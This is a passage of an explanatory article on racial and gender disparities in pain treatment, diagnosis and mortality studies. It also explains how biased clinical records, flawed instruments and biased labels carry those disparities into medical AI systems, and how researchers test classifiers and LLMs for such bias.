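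Black and white patients received painkillers about equally often (55% and 57%), but clinicians gave opioids to 20.7% of Black patients and 43.1% of white patients. Black patients more often received only weaker drugs. After adjustment for pain score, age, insurance, urgency and other factors, Black patients had about one-fifth the odds of receiving an opioid. The adjusted probabilities were 12% for Black patients and 34% for white patients, so Black patients were about a third as likely to receive one.

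The estimates are imprecise because only about 9% of the visits were by Black patients. The true share of Black patients who received opioids could have been as low as 5% or as high as 36%. The analysis also did not adjust for which hospital patients visited. If Black families more often used hospitals that gave few opioids to anyone, a national gap would appear even if each hospital treated patients of all races alike.

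*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pain Management of Children With Limb Fractures* rules out that explanation by looking at a single hospital, Boston Children's. Among 4,780 children with suspected appendicitis, the adjusted odds of receiving an opioid were 25% lower for Black children than for white children. If 35% of the white children had received one, about 29% of the Black children would have, a gap of 6 points. The racial gap was therefore present within one hospital but much smaller than in the national survey.

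The results for broken bones are less consistent. Goyal and colleagues mention that other researchers, using the same national survey, found no racial difference in pain relief for children's fractures. In Boston, Black children's odds of receiving an opioid for a fracture were 39% lower than white children's, a larger gap than for appendicitis, yet Black children were more likely to receive a painkiller of some kind. None of these studies could show whether families had declined opioids, or whether some of the white children had received a stronger drug than they needed.

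The evidence on women is more consistent. *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (Guzikevits and colleagues, 2024) examined 21,851 discharge notes for emergency patients with pain in Israel and the United States. In Israel, 38% of women and 47% of men left with a prescription for pain relief, compared with 26% of women and 31% of men in the United States (King's College London, *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men*, 2024). The gap between women and men remained after adjustment for the patient's pain score and many features of the patient, physician and department.

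Nurses were also 10% less likely to record a pain score for women. The score in a record depends partly on the clinician who enters it. If nurses record lower scores for women than the women report, adjusting for those scores removes part of the bias that researchers are trying to measure.

*The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia*, an analysis of 106,888 helicopter rescue missions, similarly found that women received fewer and weaker painkillers than men with similar pain. Treatment, once started, reduced pain about equally in both. The difference therefore seems to arise when clinicians decide whether to give a drug and how strong it should be. Some may worry more about side effects such as nausea in women. That would be a medical reason if women's risk is higher, but clinician bias if they overestimate it.

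Large record studies can also detect differences too small to matter. In *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, based on about 30,000 visits, women waited an average of 10.9 minutes for triage and men 10.3, a statistically significant difference of only about 36 seconds. The difference was larger in *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department*, where women with abdominal pain waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for their first painkiller, which a patient in severe pain would notice.

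### Schizophrenia in Black Americans

Clinician bias can lead to too many diagnoses as well as too few. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) combined 55 sets of results from the United States and found that the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 2.4 times as high for Black people as for white people. Van der Ven et al. (2024) pooled 47 studies of schizophrenia and related symptoms and found odds 2.1 times as high.

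These figures could mean that clinicians wrongly diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients, that they overlook it in white patients, or that more Black Americans have the illness. To separate the effect of clinicians' judgement from real differences in illness, Olbert and colleagues compared ordinary clinical diagnoses with diagnoses from structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks set questions and applies set rules. If clinicians' unguided judgement caused the whole gap, it should disappear in the structured interviews.

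The odds ratio was 2.43 with ordinary diagnosis and 1.77 with structured interviews. Bias in ordinary diagnosis could produce such a drop, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only 14 studies had used structured interviews. The ratio of 1.77 is still large. Interviewers may apply even fixed rules unevenly, for instance when deciding whether an answer counts as a delusion. Schizophrenia may also be more common among Black Americans, perhaps because of the conditions in which they live.

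### Heart attacks and the physician's gender

If something about the patients causes a gap, the gap should be much the same whoever treats them. *Patient-physician gender concordance and increased mortality among female heart attack patients* (Greenwood, Carnahan and Huang, 2018) applied this idea to 581,845 heart attack patients admitted by Florida emergency departments between 1991 and 2010. Emergency patients have little say in who treats them, so the researchers assumed that the pairing of patient and physician was close to random. Overall, 11.9% of the patients died.

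The paper's main figure is that survival was 1.52 percentage points lower for women with male physicians than for men with female physicians. Those groups differ in both the patient's gender and the physician's, so it is more useful to compare the survival gap between men and women among male physicians' patients with the same gap among female physicians' patients. The researchers estimated the difference between these gaps in several ways.

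| How patients were compared | Women's survival below men's, male physicians | Women's survival below men's, female physicians | P value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital and quarter of the year | 0.76 points | 0.28 points | 0.15 |
| Same physician | 0.72 points | 0.61 points | 0.72 |
| Same physician, each woman paired with a man | 1.14 points | −0.10 points | 0.03 |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. When Greenwood and colleagues put all the physicians into one model, the extra disadvantage for women with male physicians was between 0.4 and 1.8 points and was significant in five of six versions. The paper also states that survival was two to three times higher for women with female physicians, which cannot be right because about 88% of all patients survived. In the comparison within hospitals, women's shortfall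 in survival compared with men was nearly three times as large with male physicians as with female physicians.

The result is therefore suggestive but depends on the method. Women treated by male physicians did better in hospitals where more of the physicians treating heart attacks were women. This may be because male physicians learn from female colleagues, but those hospitals may also be better in other ways.

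Research on surgeons suggests a different explanation. *The association between physician sex and patient outcomes*, a systematic review, covers nine studies of whether patients do better with a physician of their own sex. In Canadian data on 1.3 million people, both women and men were more likely to die if their surgeon was a man. US Medicare data showed the same pattern. Bias against women would not explain why men also did worse with male surgeons. Female surgeons may have had better results, or easier cases.

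Even that advantage may reflect other differences between female and male physicians. Sergeant, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied 171,625 hospital patients in *Variations in Processes of Care and Outcomes for Hospitalized General Medicine Patients*. Patients with female physicians were less likely to die, but the difference was no longer significant once the study adjusted for other physician characteristics.

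### Black newborns and the race of their physician

Two years after the heart attack study, Greenwood and a partly different team applied the same idea to race. *Physician-patient racial concordance and disparities in birthing mortality for newborns (2020)* reported that Black newborns' extra risk of death, compared with white newborns, was half as large when their physician was Black. The researchers used Florida hospital data from 1992 to 2015 and identified physicians' race from online photographs.

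In the raw data, 0.3% of white newborns died, whatever the race of their physician. Among Black newborns, 0.9% died with a white physician and 0.4% with a Black one. After all adjustments, having a Black physician was associated with mortality 0.13 percentage points lower for Black newborns, about one-sixth of their 0.8% average. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Black newborns die less when cared for by Black doctors* put the possible benefit at about 1,400 lives a year nationally. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson referred to the research in a 2023 Supreme Court dissent on university admissions.

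The adjustments covered the 65 most common health conditions in the birth data, but not birth weight below 1,500 grams. Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, explain that the coding system splits this condition into 30 codes, each too rare to make the list. Yet babies this small accounted for 81% of deaths among Black newborns nationally in 2007, and 66% among white newborns.

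An omitted condition distorts the result only if its frequency also differs between the groups being compared, as that of very low birth weight did here. Among white physicians' patients, 3.37% of Black newborns and 1.12% of white newborns had a very low birth weight, a difference of 2.25 percentage points. Among Black physicians' patients, the figures were 1.42% and 1.26%, a difference of 0.16 points. White physicians thus treated a disproportionate share of the smallest Black babies. The data do not show why, but hospitals may pass such babies to specialists who are more often white.

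Very low birth weight raised a baby's chance of dying in the hospital by about 18 percentage points, whatever the physician's race. The imbalance in very low birth weight was 2.25 − 0.16, or about 2.1 percentage points, and 18% of that is 0.38 points. The raw advantage of having a Black physician was 0.49 points, so the imbalance accounts for more than three-quarters of it.

Borjas and VerBruggen obtained the same data, reproduced the original result and then changed the list of health conditions. All the estimates below also adjust for insurance, date, hospital and individual physician.

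| Health conditions in the adjustment | Change in Black newborns' mortality with a Black physician |
|---|---|
| 65 most common, original study | −0.13 points |
| 65 most common, reanalysis | −0.14 points |
| None | −0.13 points |
| Very low birth weight only | −0.03 points |
| The 30 codes for very low birth weight | −0.01 points |

Removing all 65 conditions from the adjustment hardly changed the estimate, but adding the right one eliminated most of it. Adjusting for many conditions therefore gives little reassurance in a study of deaths if those conditions were chosen because they are common.

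The reanalysis removes the evidence that the physician's race has an effect, but it does not prove that there is none. With the single indicator for birth weight, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 0.11 points, which is close to the original estimate, to an increase of 0.04. The original researchers had warned that an important variable might be missing. The disparity in newborn deaths remains. Much of it reflects how many Black babies are born very small, so the search for causes has to include what happens before birth.

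Adjusting for every available variable could have hidden the harm that the study was meant to find, because some diagnoses in a newborn's record, such as an infection acquired in the hospital, may result from poor care. Birth weight avoids this problem because it is fixed before the physician takes over.

The heart attack study used the same state's hospital data and a similar list of conditions, the 43 most common. A rare but deadly complication could distort its result in the same way if women who had it were especially likely to be treated by male physicians.

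### The outcome test

Researchers can never be sure that they have adjusted for everything. The outcome test tries to avoid this problem by comparing the results of medical tests that clinicians ordered, so researchers don't need to know what the clinician saw in each patient. Suppose a physician scans men whose risk of heart disease is above 10% but scans women only if their risk is above 20%. The women who get a scan will tend to be sicker, so a larger share of their scans should find disease. A higher share of positive results in one group is therefore a sign that physicians have been too reluctant to test that group.

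The share of positive results is an imperfect measure of bias because it averages over everyone tested, while bias concerns the patients near the cutoff. The average also depends on how far above the cutoff the other patients are. In an invented example, 120 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women have heart disease, and a scan always finds it.

- Among the men, 800 have a 5% risk and 200 have a 40% risk.
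- Among the women, 400 have a 6% risk, 400 have a 12% risk and 200 have a 24% risk.

The average risk is 12% in both groups, but the men's risks are more spread out.

| Rule for ordering a scan | People scanned | Scans that find disease | Sick people not scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, risk above 10% | 200 | 80 (40%) | 40 of 120 |
| Women, risk above 10% | 600 | 96 (16%) | 24 of 120 |
| Women, risk above 20% | 200 | 48 (24%) | 72 of 120 |

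When the physician applies the same 10% rule to everyone, 40% of the men's scans and 16% of the women's find disease. The outcome test would suggest that the physician is too reluctant to scan men, although the rule is the same for both groups.

Under the unfair 20% rule for women, the physician requires twice as high a risk to scan a woman as to scan a man, and misses 60% of the women with heart disease compared with 33% of the men. Women's scans still find disease less often than men's (24% compared with 40%), so the outcome test would again wrongly suggest bias against men.

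A better comparison would use only patients who barely qualified for a scan. That requires estimating each patient's risk as the physician saw it, but an estimate from the records can miss the same factors as any other adjustment. Records also lack scan results for people who were never scanned, which causes further problems when developers train AI systems on the records.

### Where records and experiments agree and clash

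Records and experiments agree most closely on women's pain. Guzikevits and colleagues analyzed discharge notes and also gave 109 nurses written cases, in which the nurses judged women's pain to be less intense than men's. The experiment shows that gender alone can change a clinician's judgement, and the discharge notes show the kind of gap this would produce in practice. Male and female physicians both prescribed less pain relief to women, and the helicopter data showed no benefit from having a clinician of the same gender. Both results count against the idea that the problem is mainly men failing to understand women.

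For heart disease, the patient records agree only partly with Schulman's study. Emergency departments were more likely to miss heart trouble and send the patient home when the patient was nonwhite or a younger woman. Schulman's physicians, who saw an abnormal stress test result, referred white women as often as white men. Clear test results may explain the difference, since patients in Pope's data with a normal or unclear ECG were also more likely to be sent home by mistake.

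Black children with appendicitis received far fewer opioids than white children, but they received some painkiller about as often. Goyal and colleagues suggest that clinicians recognize the pain equally but respond to it differently. That would be consistent with Hoffman's medical trainees, who did not, on the whole, rate a Black patient's pain lower. A clinician who trusts one family less with opioids, or fears the drug more, could give two children the same pain score but different drugs.

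Neither kind of study has firmly linked these gaps to implicit bias. The large record studies did not measure clinicians' attitudes. Campbell (2025), in *Healthcare inequities and healthcare providers*, argues that implicit bias contributes to poor care, but acknowledges that a review of 81 studies found no consistent link between implicit bias and worse patient outcomes.

Findings from patient records and vignette experiments differ most clearly for schizophrenia. In records, Black Americans have more than twice the odds of the diagnosis. In the vignette experiments that Abbey and colleagues reviewed, the limited evidence of any difference suggested more diagnoses in white patients. One possible explanation is that the illness is more common among Black Americans, which an experiment with identical cases would not show. Another is that bias enters during the interview, which vignettes leave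 out, when a psychiatrist must judge whether a patient's distrust is a delusion or a sensible reaction to experience. Researchers could test the second explanation by filming interviews in which Black and white actors give the same answers, then having clinicians write down the symptoms themselves.

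## How unequal care enters the data that train AI systems

Developers train many medical AI systems on hospital records, so the systems can learn from unequal care. Inequality can enter the data through clinicians' decisions about whom to test, instruments that err more for some patients, the wording of clinical notes, and the choice of which hospitals and patients supply the data.

### Patients who were never tested

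A developer who wants to predict a disease needs a label for every patient, but clinicians test only some of them. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that researchers often label untested patients negative. Researchers do this because a system trained only on tested patients might work only for the few people clinicians already suspected were ill. Many systems that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, use labels based on laboratory tests, so a patient who never had the tests counts as free of sepsis.

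In an invented example, each of two groups of 10,000 patients includes 1,000 people with a disease. Clinicians test 80% of the sick patients in group A and 60% of those in group B, and the test is always right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick patients who get the test | 800 | 600 |
| Sick patients labeled healthy | 200 | 400 |
| True disease rate | 10% | 10% |
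| Recorded disease rate | 8% | 6% |

The disease is equally common in both groups, but in the records it is a quarter less common in group B. A system that can tell the groups apart will learn to rate group B's risk at 6% on average. If clinicians then use its scores to decide whom to test, they will test even fewer people in group B.

Chang and colleagues call any difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship", because a missing test hides the patient's true condition. They use the narrower term "undertesting" when clinicians test one group less than another at the same level of risk. If a group gets fewer tests only because it is healthier, there is disparate censorship but no undertesting.

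Even undertesting does not always make a system less accurate for the undertested group. Chang and colleagues used proofs and simulations to study how well a system ranks sick patients above healthy ones, and found that the result depends on how the groups differ:

- If the groups have the same mix of symptoms and test results, and these predict the disease equally well in both, the system cannot tell the groups apart and ranks them equally well. In the invented example, it would rate both groups' risk at 7% on average, which is too low for everyone.
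- If one group has a higher risk, undertesting that group creates a gap in accuracy. Undertesting the lower-risk group made little difference in the simulations, because that group had fewer sick patients to miss.
- If the disease looks different in the two groups, as heart attacks may in men and women, a gap can appear when the signs that prompt a test are not the ones that best predict the disease in that group.

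Good ranking does not guarantee a fair decision. A system could rank the patients in group B perfectly and still score most of them below the threshold at which clinicians order a test.

In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared how often Black and white patients were tested in emergency departments in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In Boston, clinicians ordered a complete blood count in 69.6% of white patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients' visits. But the white patients were older and had more urgent triage scores. When the researchers matched visits by age, sex, main complaint and triage score, the gap shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. For blood cultures, which detect infections in the blood, the matched rates were 10.3% for white patients and 9.5% for Black patients.

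The gap was reversed for troponin, the blood test for heart damage. After matching, clinicians in Boston ordered it for 19.3% of Black patients and 17.2% of white patients, with the same pattern among women. At these hospitals, the Black woman with chest pain in the earlier example would, if anything, have been slightly more likely to get the test than a similar white woman.

These gaps are much smaller than the 20 points in the invented example, but they could still affect labels. If bloodstream infections were equally common in both groups and cultures found them in proportion to the number ordered, Black patients' recorded infection rate would be about 8% lower than white patients'. The researchers could not tell whether Black patients had too few cultures or white patients too many. They also noted that nurses may assign triage scores unequally, but matching patients without those scores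 gave similar results.

Developers can avoid the problem when everyone has had the test. For example, a diabetes label based only on a doctor's diagnosis depends partly on how often a person sees a doctor, so *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) combines the diagnosis with blood test results from a health survey. Hospital records rarely allow this, because hospitals do not give every patient every test.

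### Instruments and formulas that err by group

Testing everyone does not solve the problem if the test is less accurate for one group. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, but skin pigment also absorbs light. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with more accurate measurements from arterial blood samples. They looked for patients whose oximeter read 92% to 96%, which seems acceptable, but whose true oxygen level was below 88%, which is dangerously low.

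At the University of Michigan, 12% of such readings in Black patients and 4% in white patients hid low oxygen, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). In a second set of data from several hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%. The Michigan data included only 276 Black patients, but the second set had 1,050, Physician's Weekly (2021) reports. A later study of more than 26,000 patients at three US medical centers also found hidden low oxygen significantly more often in Black patients, according to NEJM Clinician.

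A Black patient with a true oxygen level of 87% and a reading of 94% therefore enters the data as someone with adequate oxygen. The error tends to go unnoticed, because a clinician who sees 94% has less reason to order the blood test that would reveal it. An AI system that uses the reading as an input will underestimate how ill the patient is. If developers label patients by whether their readings are low, this patient's label will be wrong too.

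The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect pulse oximeter readings (FDA, *Pulse Oximeters*). In January 2025 it proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on more people and assess skin tone both by eye and by an objective measurement. The FDA expects some oximeters already on the market to meet the new criteria without major changes. The proposal was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

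Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports that a new blood-oxygen sensor has a typical error of 1.6 percentage points across diverse skin tones. This single figure does not show whether the error is the same for dark and light skin.

Some medical formulas were designed to give different results by race. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. The standard US formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function. US patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate falls to 20. For two patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level, the formula could give an estimate of 18 if the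 patient was white and 21 if the patient was Black, so only the white patient qualified.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that does not use race. The national transplant network later required hospitals to use race-free formulas and to restore waiting time that Black patients had lost. Lung tests have changed in a similar way. They compare how much air a patient can blow out with the amount expected for a healthy person. The expected amount used to be lower for Black patients, so they had to lose more lung function before the result counted as abnormal. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended using one set of expected values for everyone.

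*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) argues that ignoring race would harm patients of all races, because doctors make better decisions when they use everything that predicts illness. This argument is strong if the data measure illness equally well in every group, but it fails if the labels are biased. In the invented example, knowing a patient's group helps a system predict group B's recorded rate of 6%, but moves its estimate further from the true rate of 10%. Removing race does not guarantee accuracy either. The new kidney formula tends to give estimates that are slightly too low for Black patients and slightly too high for others.

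New formulas and devices do not correct old records. A developer who combines kidney results from 2015 and 2025 may see a Black patient's estimated kidney function fall when only the formula changed. If the records include the creatinine level, the developer can recalculate the old estimates. The developer cannot correct an old oximeter reading unless someone took a blood sample at the same time.

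### What clinicians write about patients

AI systems increasingly learn from clinicians' notes as well as test results. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* reviews research on fairness in medical AI, including a study by Sun and colleagues. They used a machine-learning model to search patients' notes for negative descriptions, such as "noncompliant" or "agitated". Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having at least one in their notes. If 5% of other patients had a negative description, for example, about 12% of Black patients would.

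Counting words cannot show whether a description was fair, because some patients do refuse treatment. But wording can also express doubt without adding medical information. "Claims to have severe pain" and "has severe pain" may describe the same conversation, and an LLM reading the note has no other account of it. Records can also omit information. In the emergency records from Israel and the United States, nurses were less likely to record a pain score for women, which left a system with less evidence of their pain.

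Developers also take labels from clinicians' reports. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) analyzes an entry to a competition to detect abnormalities in knee MRI scans. The training data included 4,407 scans with radiologists' reports, but specialists had labeled only 58 of them. Radiologists write reports to answer a referring clinician's question and may leave out findings that don't bear on it. A system trained on the reports learns to leave them out too. If clinicians asked narrower questions about one group of patients, that group's labels would omit more findings.

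### Groups with few patients in the data

Training usually aims to reduce a system's average error, so a small group of patients has little influence on the result. Suppose a shadow on a scan means disease in 40% of the majority group but 10% of a minority group, and the minority makes up 5% of the patients with the shadow. A system that cannot tell the groups apart will learn that the shadow means disease in 38.5% of patients. That estimate is close to the majority's rate but almost four times the minority's.

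Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025), in *Bias by Design?*, looked for such problems in a Spanish project that developed AI for diseases of old age. Most participants lived in cities because the hospitals were there. One study recruited from a private hospital, whose patients tend to be wealthier. The Parkinson's disease study underrepresented women in their eighties.

Some people were in the data but did not fit its categories. The hearing-loss study recorded occupation, because noisy work can damage hearing, but its standard list of jobs did not include homemakers. When the researchers added that category, it included 35% of the women and none of the men.

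Leaving a group out of the training data does not always make a system worse for that group. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion* also describes a system that Noseworthy and colleagues developed, using data from white patients, to detect a weakly pumping heart. It performed consistently across racial and ethnic groups, perhaps because the signs of a weak heart are much the same in all of them. When the signs differ, adding patients from the missing group should help if their labels are correct.

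### Why more data does not correct the labels

Adding more patients makes a system's estimates more precise, but it doesn't correct the error from biased labels. With 10,000 patients in group B, chance alone could put the recorded disease rate anywhere from about 5.5% to 6.5%. With a million patients, the range narrows to between about 5.95% and 6.05%. The true rate is still 10%, well above both ranges.

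More information about each patient can make predictions worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows when this happens. Its main example is predicting crime from arrests, but the same reasoning applies to health care.

In a hypothetical example, two patients each have two recorded illnesses. One has good access to doctors, who record 80% of her illnesses, so she has probably had 2.5. The other has poor access, and doctors record only 40% of his, so he has probably had five and is sicker. Next year he will have 1.5 new illnesses on average, compared with 1 for her, but doctors will record an average of only 0.6 new illnesses for him and 0.8 for her.

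| | Good access | Poor access |
|---|---|---|
| New illnesses next year | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Recorded new illnesses | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction using access | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction without access | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A system trained on recorded illnesses predicts the records perfectly if its data include each patient's access to care, but it then rates the sicker patient as healthier. Without that information, it predicts 0.7 for both patients. These predictions match the records less well but are closer, on average, to the patients' true illnesses (the mean squared error falls from 0.43 to 0.37).

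Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that developers should leave out a piece of information if, among patients who are otherwise alike, it is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with that information. The rule is hard to apply because developers can calculate the correlation with the label but usually have to guess the correlation with the true outcome. The researchers also studied data from a care-management program, in which medical spending served as the label in place of medical need.

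Standard tests of a system do not reveal label bias. Developers set aside part of the data before training and later check the system's answers against the labels in that part, which contain the same errors. In the invented example with groups A and B, a system that reproduced every label would score 100% in both groups, even though it missed 20% of the sick patients in group A and 40% in group B. If a better system found 100 of the sick patients in group B whom clinicians had never tested, the developers would count them as false alarms.

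*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that developers should not report accuracy merely as how often a system's output matches its labels. Even accurate labels may not record what a clinician needs to know. A clinician deciding whether to treat someone wants to know what would happen without treatment, but the records show what happened after whatever treatment the patient received.

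Unequal treatment can bias a label in the opposite direction from undertesting. Suppose two groups arrive at a hospital equally ill with pneumonia, and clinicians send more patients from one group to intensive care. More of that group then survive, so a system trained on deaths rates the group as lower risk. The group that received less care appears to be at higher risk, whereas undertesting would have made it appear healthier. Developers therefore need to know how clinicians made the decisions behind a label before they can tell which way it is wrong.

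### Training on patients' reports of knee pain

Some labels do not depend on a clinician's judgement. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a study in which Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained an AI system to predict how much knee pain patients reported.

Many older people have osteoarthritis of the knee, in which the joint gradually breaks down. Radiologists grade the damage on X-rays from 0 to 4 using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may add to their pain, or the grades may miss some of the damage.

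Pierson and colleagues used knee X-rays from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each knee had a pain score, based on a questionnaire, from 0 (the worst pain) to 100 (no pain). The researchers trained a neural network on data from 2,877 people to predict this score from the X-ray alone, and tested it on the other 1,295.

Black patients in the test group scored on average 10.6 points worse than other patients. The researchers measured how much of this gap remained between patients with equally severe damage, as judged first by the radiologists' grade and then by the AI system.

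| Measure of severity | Remaining gap in pain | Share of gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | 0% |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| AI system's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The AI system also explained about twice as much of the gap between lower-income and other patients as the radiologists' grade did, and nearly four times as much of the gap by education.

The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grade left out. A system trained to copy the grade would probably have left it out too, however many X-rays it learned from. Developers who tested that system against radiologists' grades could have found excellent accuracy and missed the problem.

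The network might have recognized patients' race from their X-rays and simply predicted more pain for Black patients. Pierson and colleagues found that its score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, so it was not just a substitute for race. But a score that combined real damage with clues about race would also do that. The researchers got better evidence by training a version without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. That version still explained about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did.

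On average, versions trained on the same number of X-rays from a diverse group explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The diverse data may have taught the network about kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, or it may have let the network use clues about race. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The results only partly support the stronger conclusion that Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, drew in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021): "The pain is in the knee." After accounting for the AI system's score, 57% of the racial gap remained. Some of that may come from damage that does not show on an X-ray. A comment from the UNC School of Medicine also points to psychological and social causes, including stress from racism. As Grote and Keeling note, the study did not establish what causes the pain, and the researchers could not identify which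 features of the knee the network used. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade.

The choice of label could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. Pierson and colleagues calculated that using the AI system's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%. They did not test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

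Patients' reports can replace a clinician's label for pain, but not for most diagnoses. People cannot report a tumor they don't know they have. For such diseases, developers need another check on the original diagnosis, such as giving the same test to a random sample of patients, including those clinicians would not have tested.

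## Tests of AI systems alone for differences by race and gender

An AI system can disadvantage a group of patients in two ways. It may make more errors for that group, which researchers measure by comparing its answers with the correct diagnoses of real patients. It may also give different advice when only the stated race or gender changes, which researchers measure with a counterfactual test.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A system that never uses race gives the same advice when only the patient's race changes, but it may still miss more disease in Black patients because it was trained on biased labels. A system that rates some white patients as slightly less urgent than otherwise identical Black patients fails the counterfactual test, but it could be wrong equally often for both groups.

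Researchers have mostly tested LLMs with counterfactuals, changing the patient's race or gender in the text and comparing the model's answers. They can't edit an X-ray this way, so for image classifiers they have mostly compared error rates between groups.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained classifiers on three large American collections of chest X-rays and counted how often they reported "no finding" for patients who had a disease. This miss rate was higher for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. It was higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The classifiers also raised fewer false alarms for the same groups, so they tended to call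 these patients healthy rather than making more errors of every kind.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that the data could produce such gaps even if the classifiers analyzed the images correctly. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so some of the "missed" diseases may have been labeling errors. A single cutoff for every group also produces unequal miss rates if the disease is usually milder in one group. The cause of the gaps is therefore uncertain, but a hospital that used the same cutoff for everyone would still send home more sick patients from some groups.

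A classifier might also recognize a patient's group from the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to identify patients' recorded race from chest X-rays. Given one X-ray from a Black patient and one from a patient of another race, a classifier could tell which was which 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the data. Radiologists cannot do this, and differences in body size or disease did not explain the classifiers' accuracy.

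A classifier that can recognize race may not use it to diagnose disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the classifiers that encoded patients' demographic groups most strongly also tended to have the largest gaps in error between those groups. Retraining could close the gaps at the hospitals that supplied the data, but the retrained classifiers often had gaps at other hospitals.

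Newer systems learn from X-rays paired with reports instead of a fixed list of labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared these systems with radiologists and found that they still underdiagnosed women and Black patients more than the radiologists did. Underdiagnosis was most common among Black women.

### Skin disease on dark skin

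In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested three skin classifiers on 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics. A biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis, so the labels did not depend on a doctor's judgment of the photograph. All three classifiers were worse at recognizing cancer on dark skin than on light skin. Dermatologists also did worse on the photographs of patients with dark skin, which suggests that labels based on their opinions would be less reliable for those patients.

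When the researchers trained the classifiers further on the new photographs, the gap in performance between light and dark skin closed. This is good evidence that a lack of suitable images had caused much of the gap. But the training and test photographs came from the same clinics, and the X-ray results show that a fix can fail elsewhere. A hospital that buys a retrained classifier would still need to check it on its own patients.

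### GPT-4 and 1,000 emergency cases

Zack, Lehman and colleagues' *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (2024) is an early counterfactual test of an LLM. The researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, clinical cases in which they varied the patient's race and gender, including vignettes from earlier research on clinicians' implicit bias. GPT-4's lists of possible diagnoses were more likely to include ones that fit stereotypes of the patient's group. Its recommendations for expensive procedures also differed between groups. When it invented patients for teaching, it exaggerated how strongly particular diseases are associated with particular groups.

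A larger test by Omar, Soffer and colleagues followed in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models suggested CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and no further tests more often for those described as low-income.

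*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often directed patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often as for other patients. For a patient with abdominal pain, an unneeded psychiatric assessment could delay the search for a physical cause.

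The pattern held in all nine models after correction for the number of comparisons, but Mount Sinai says the models changed their decisions only "occasionally".

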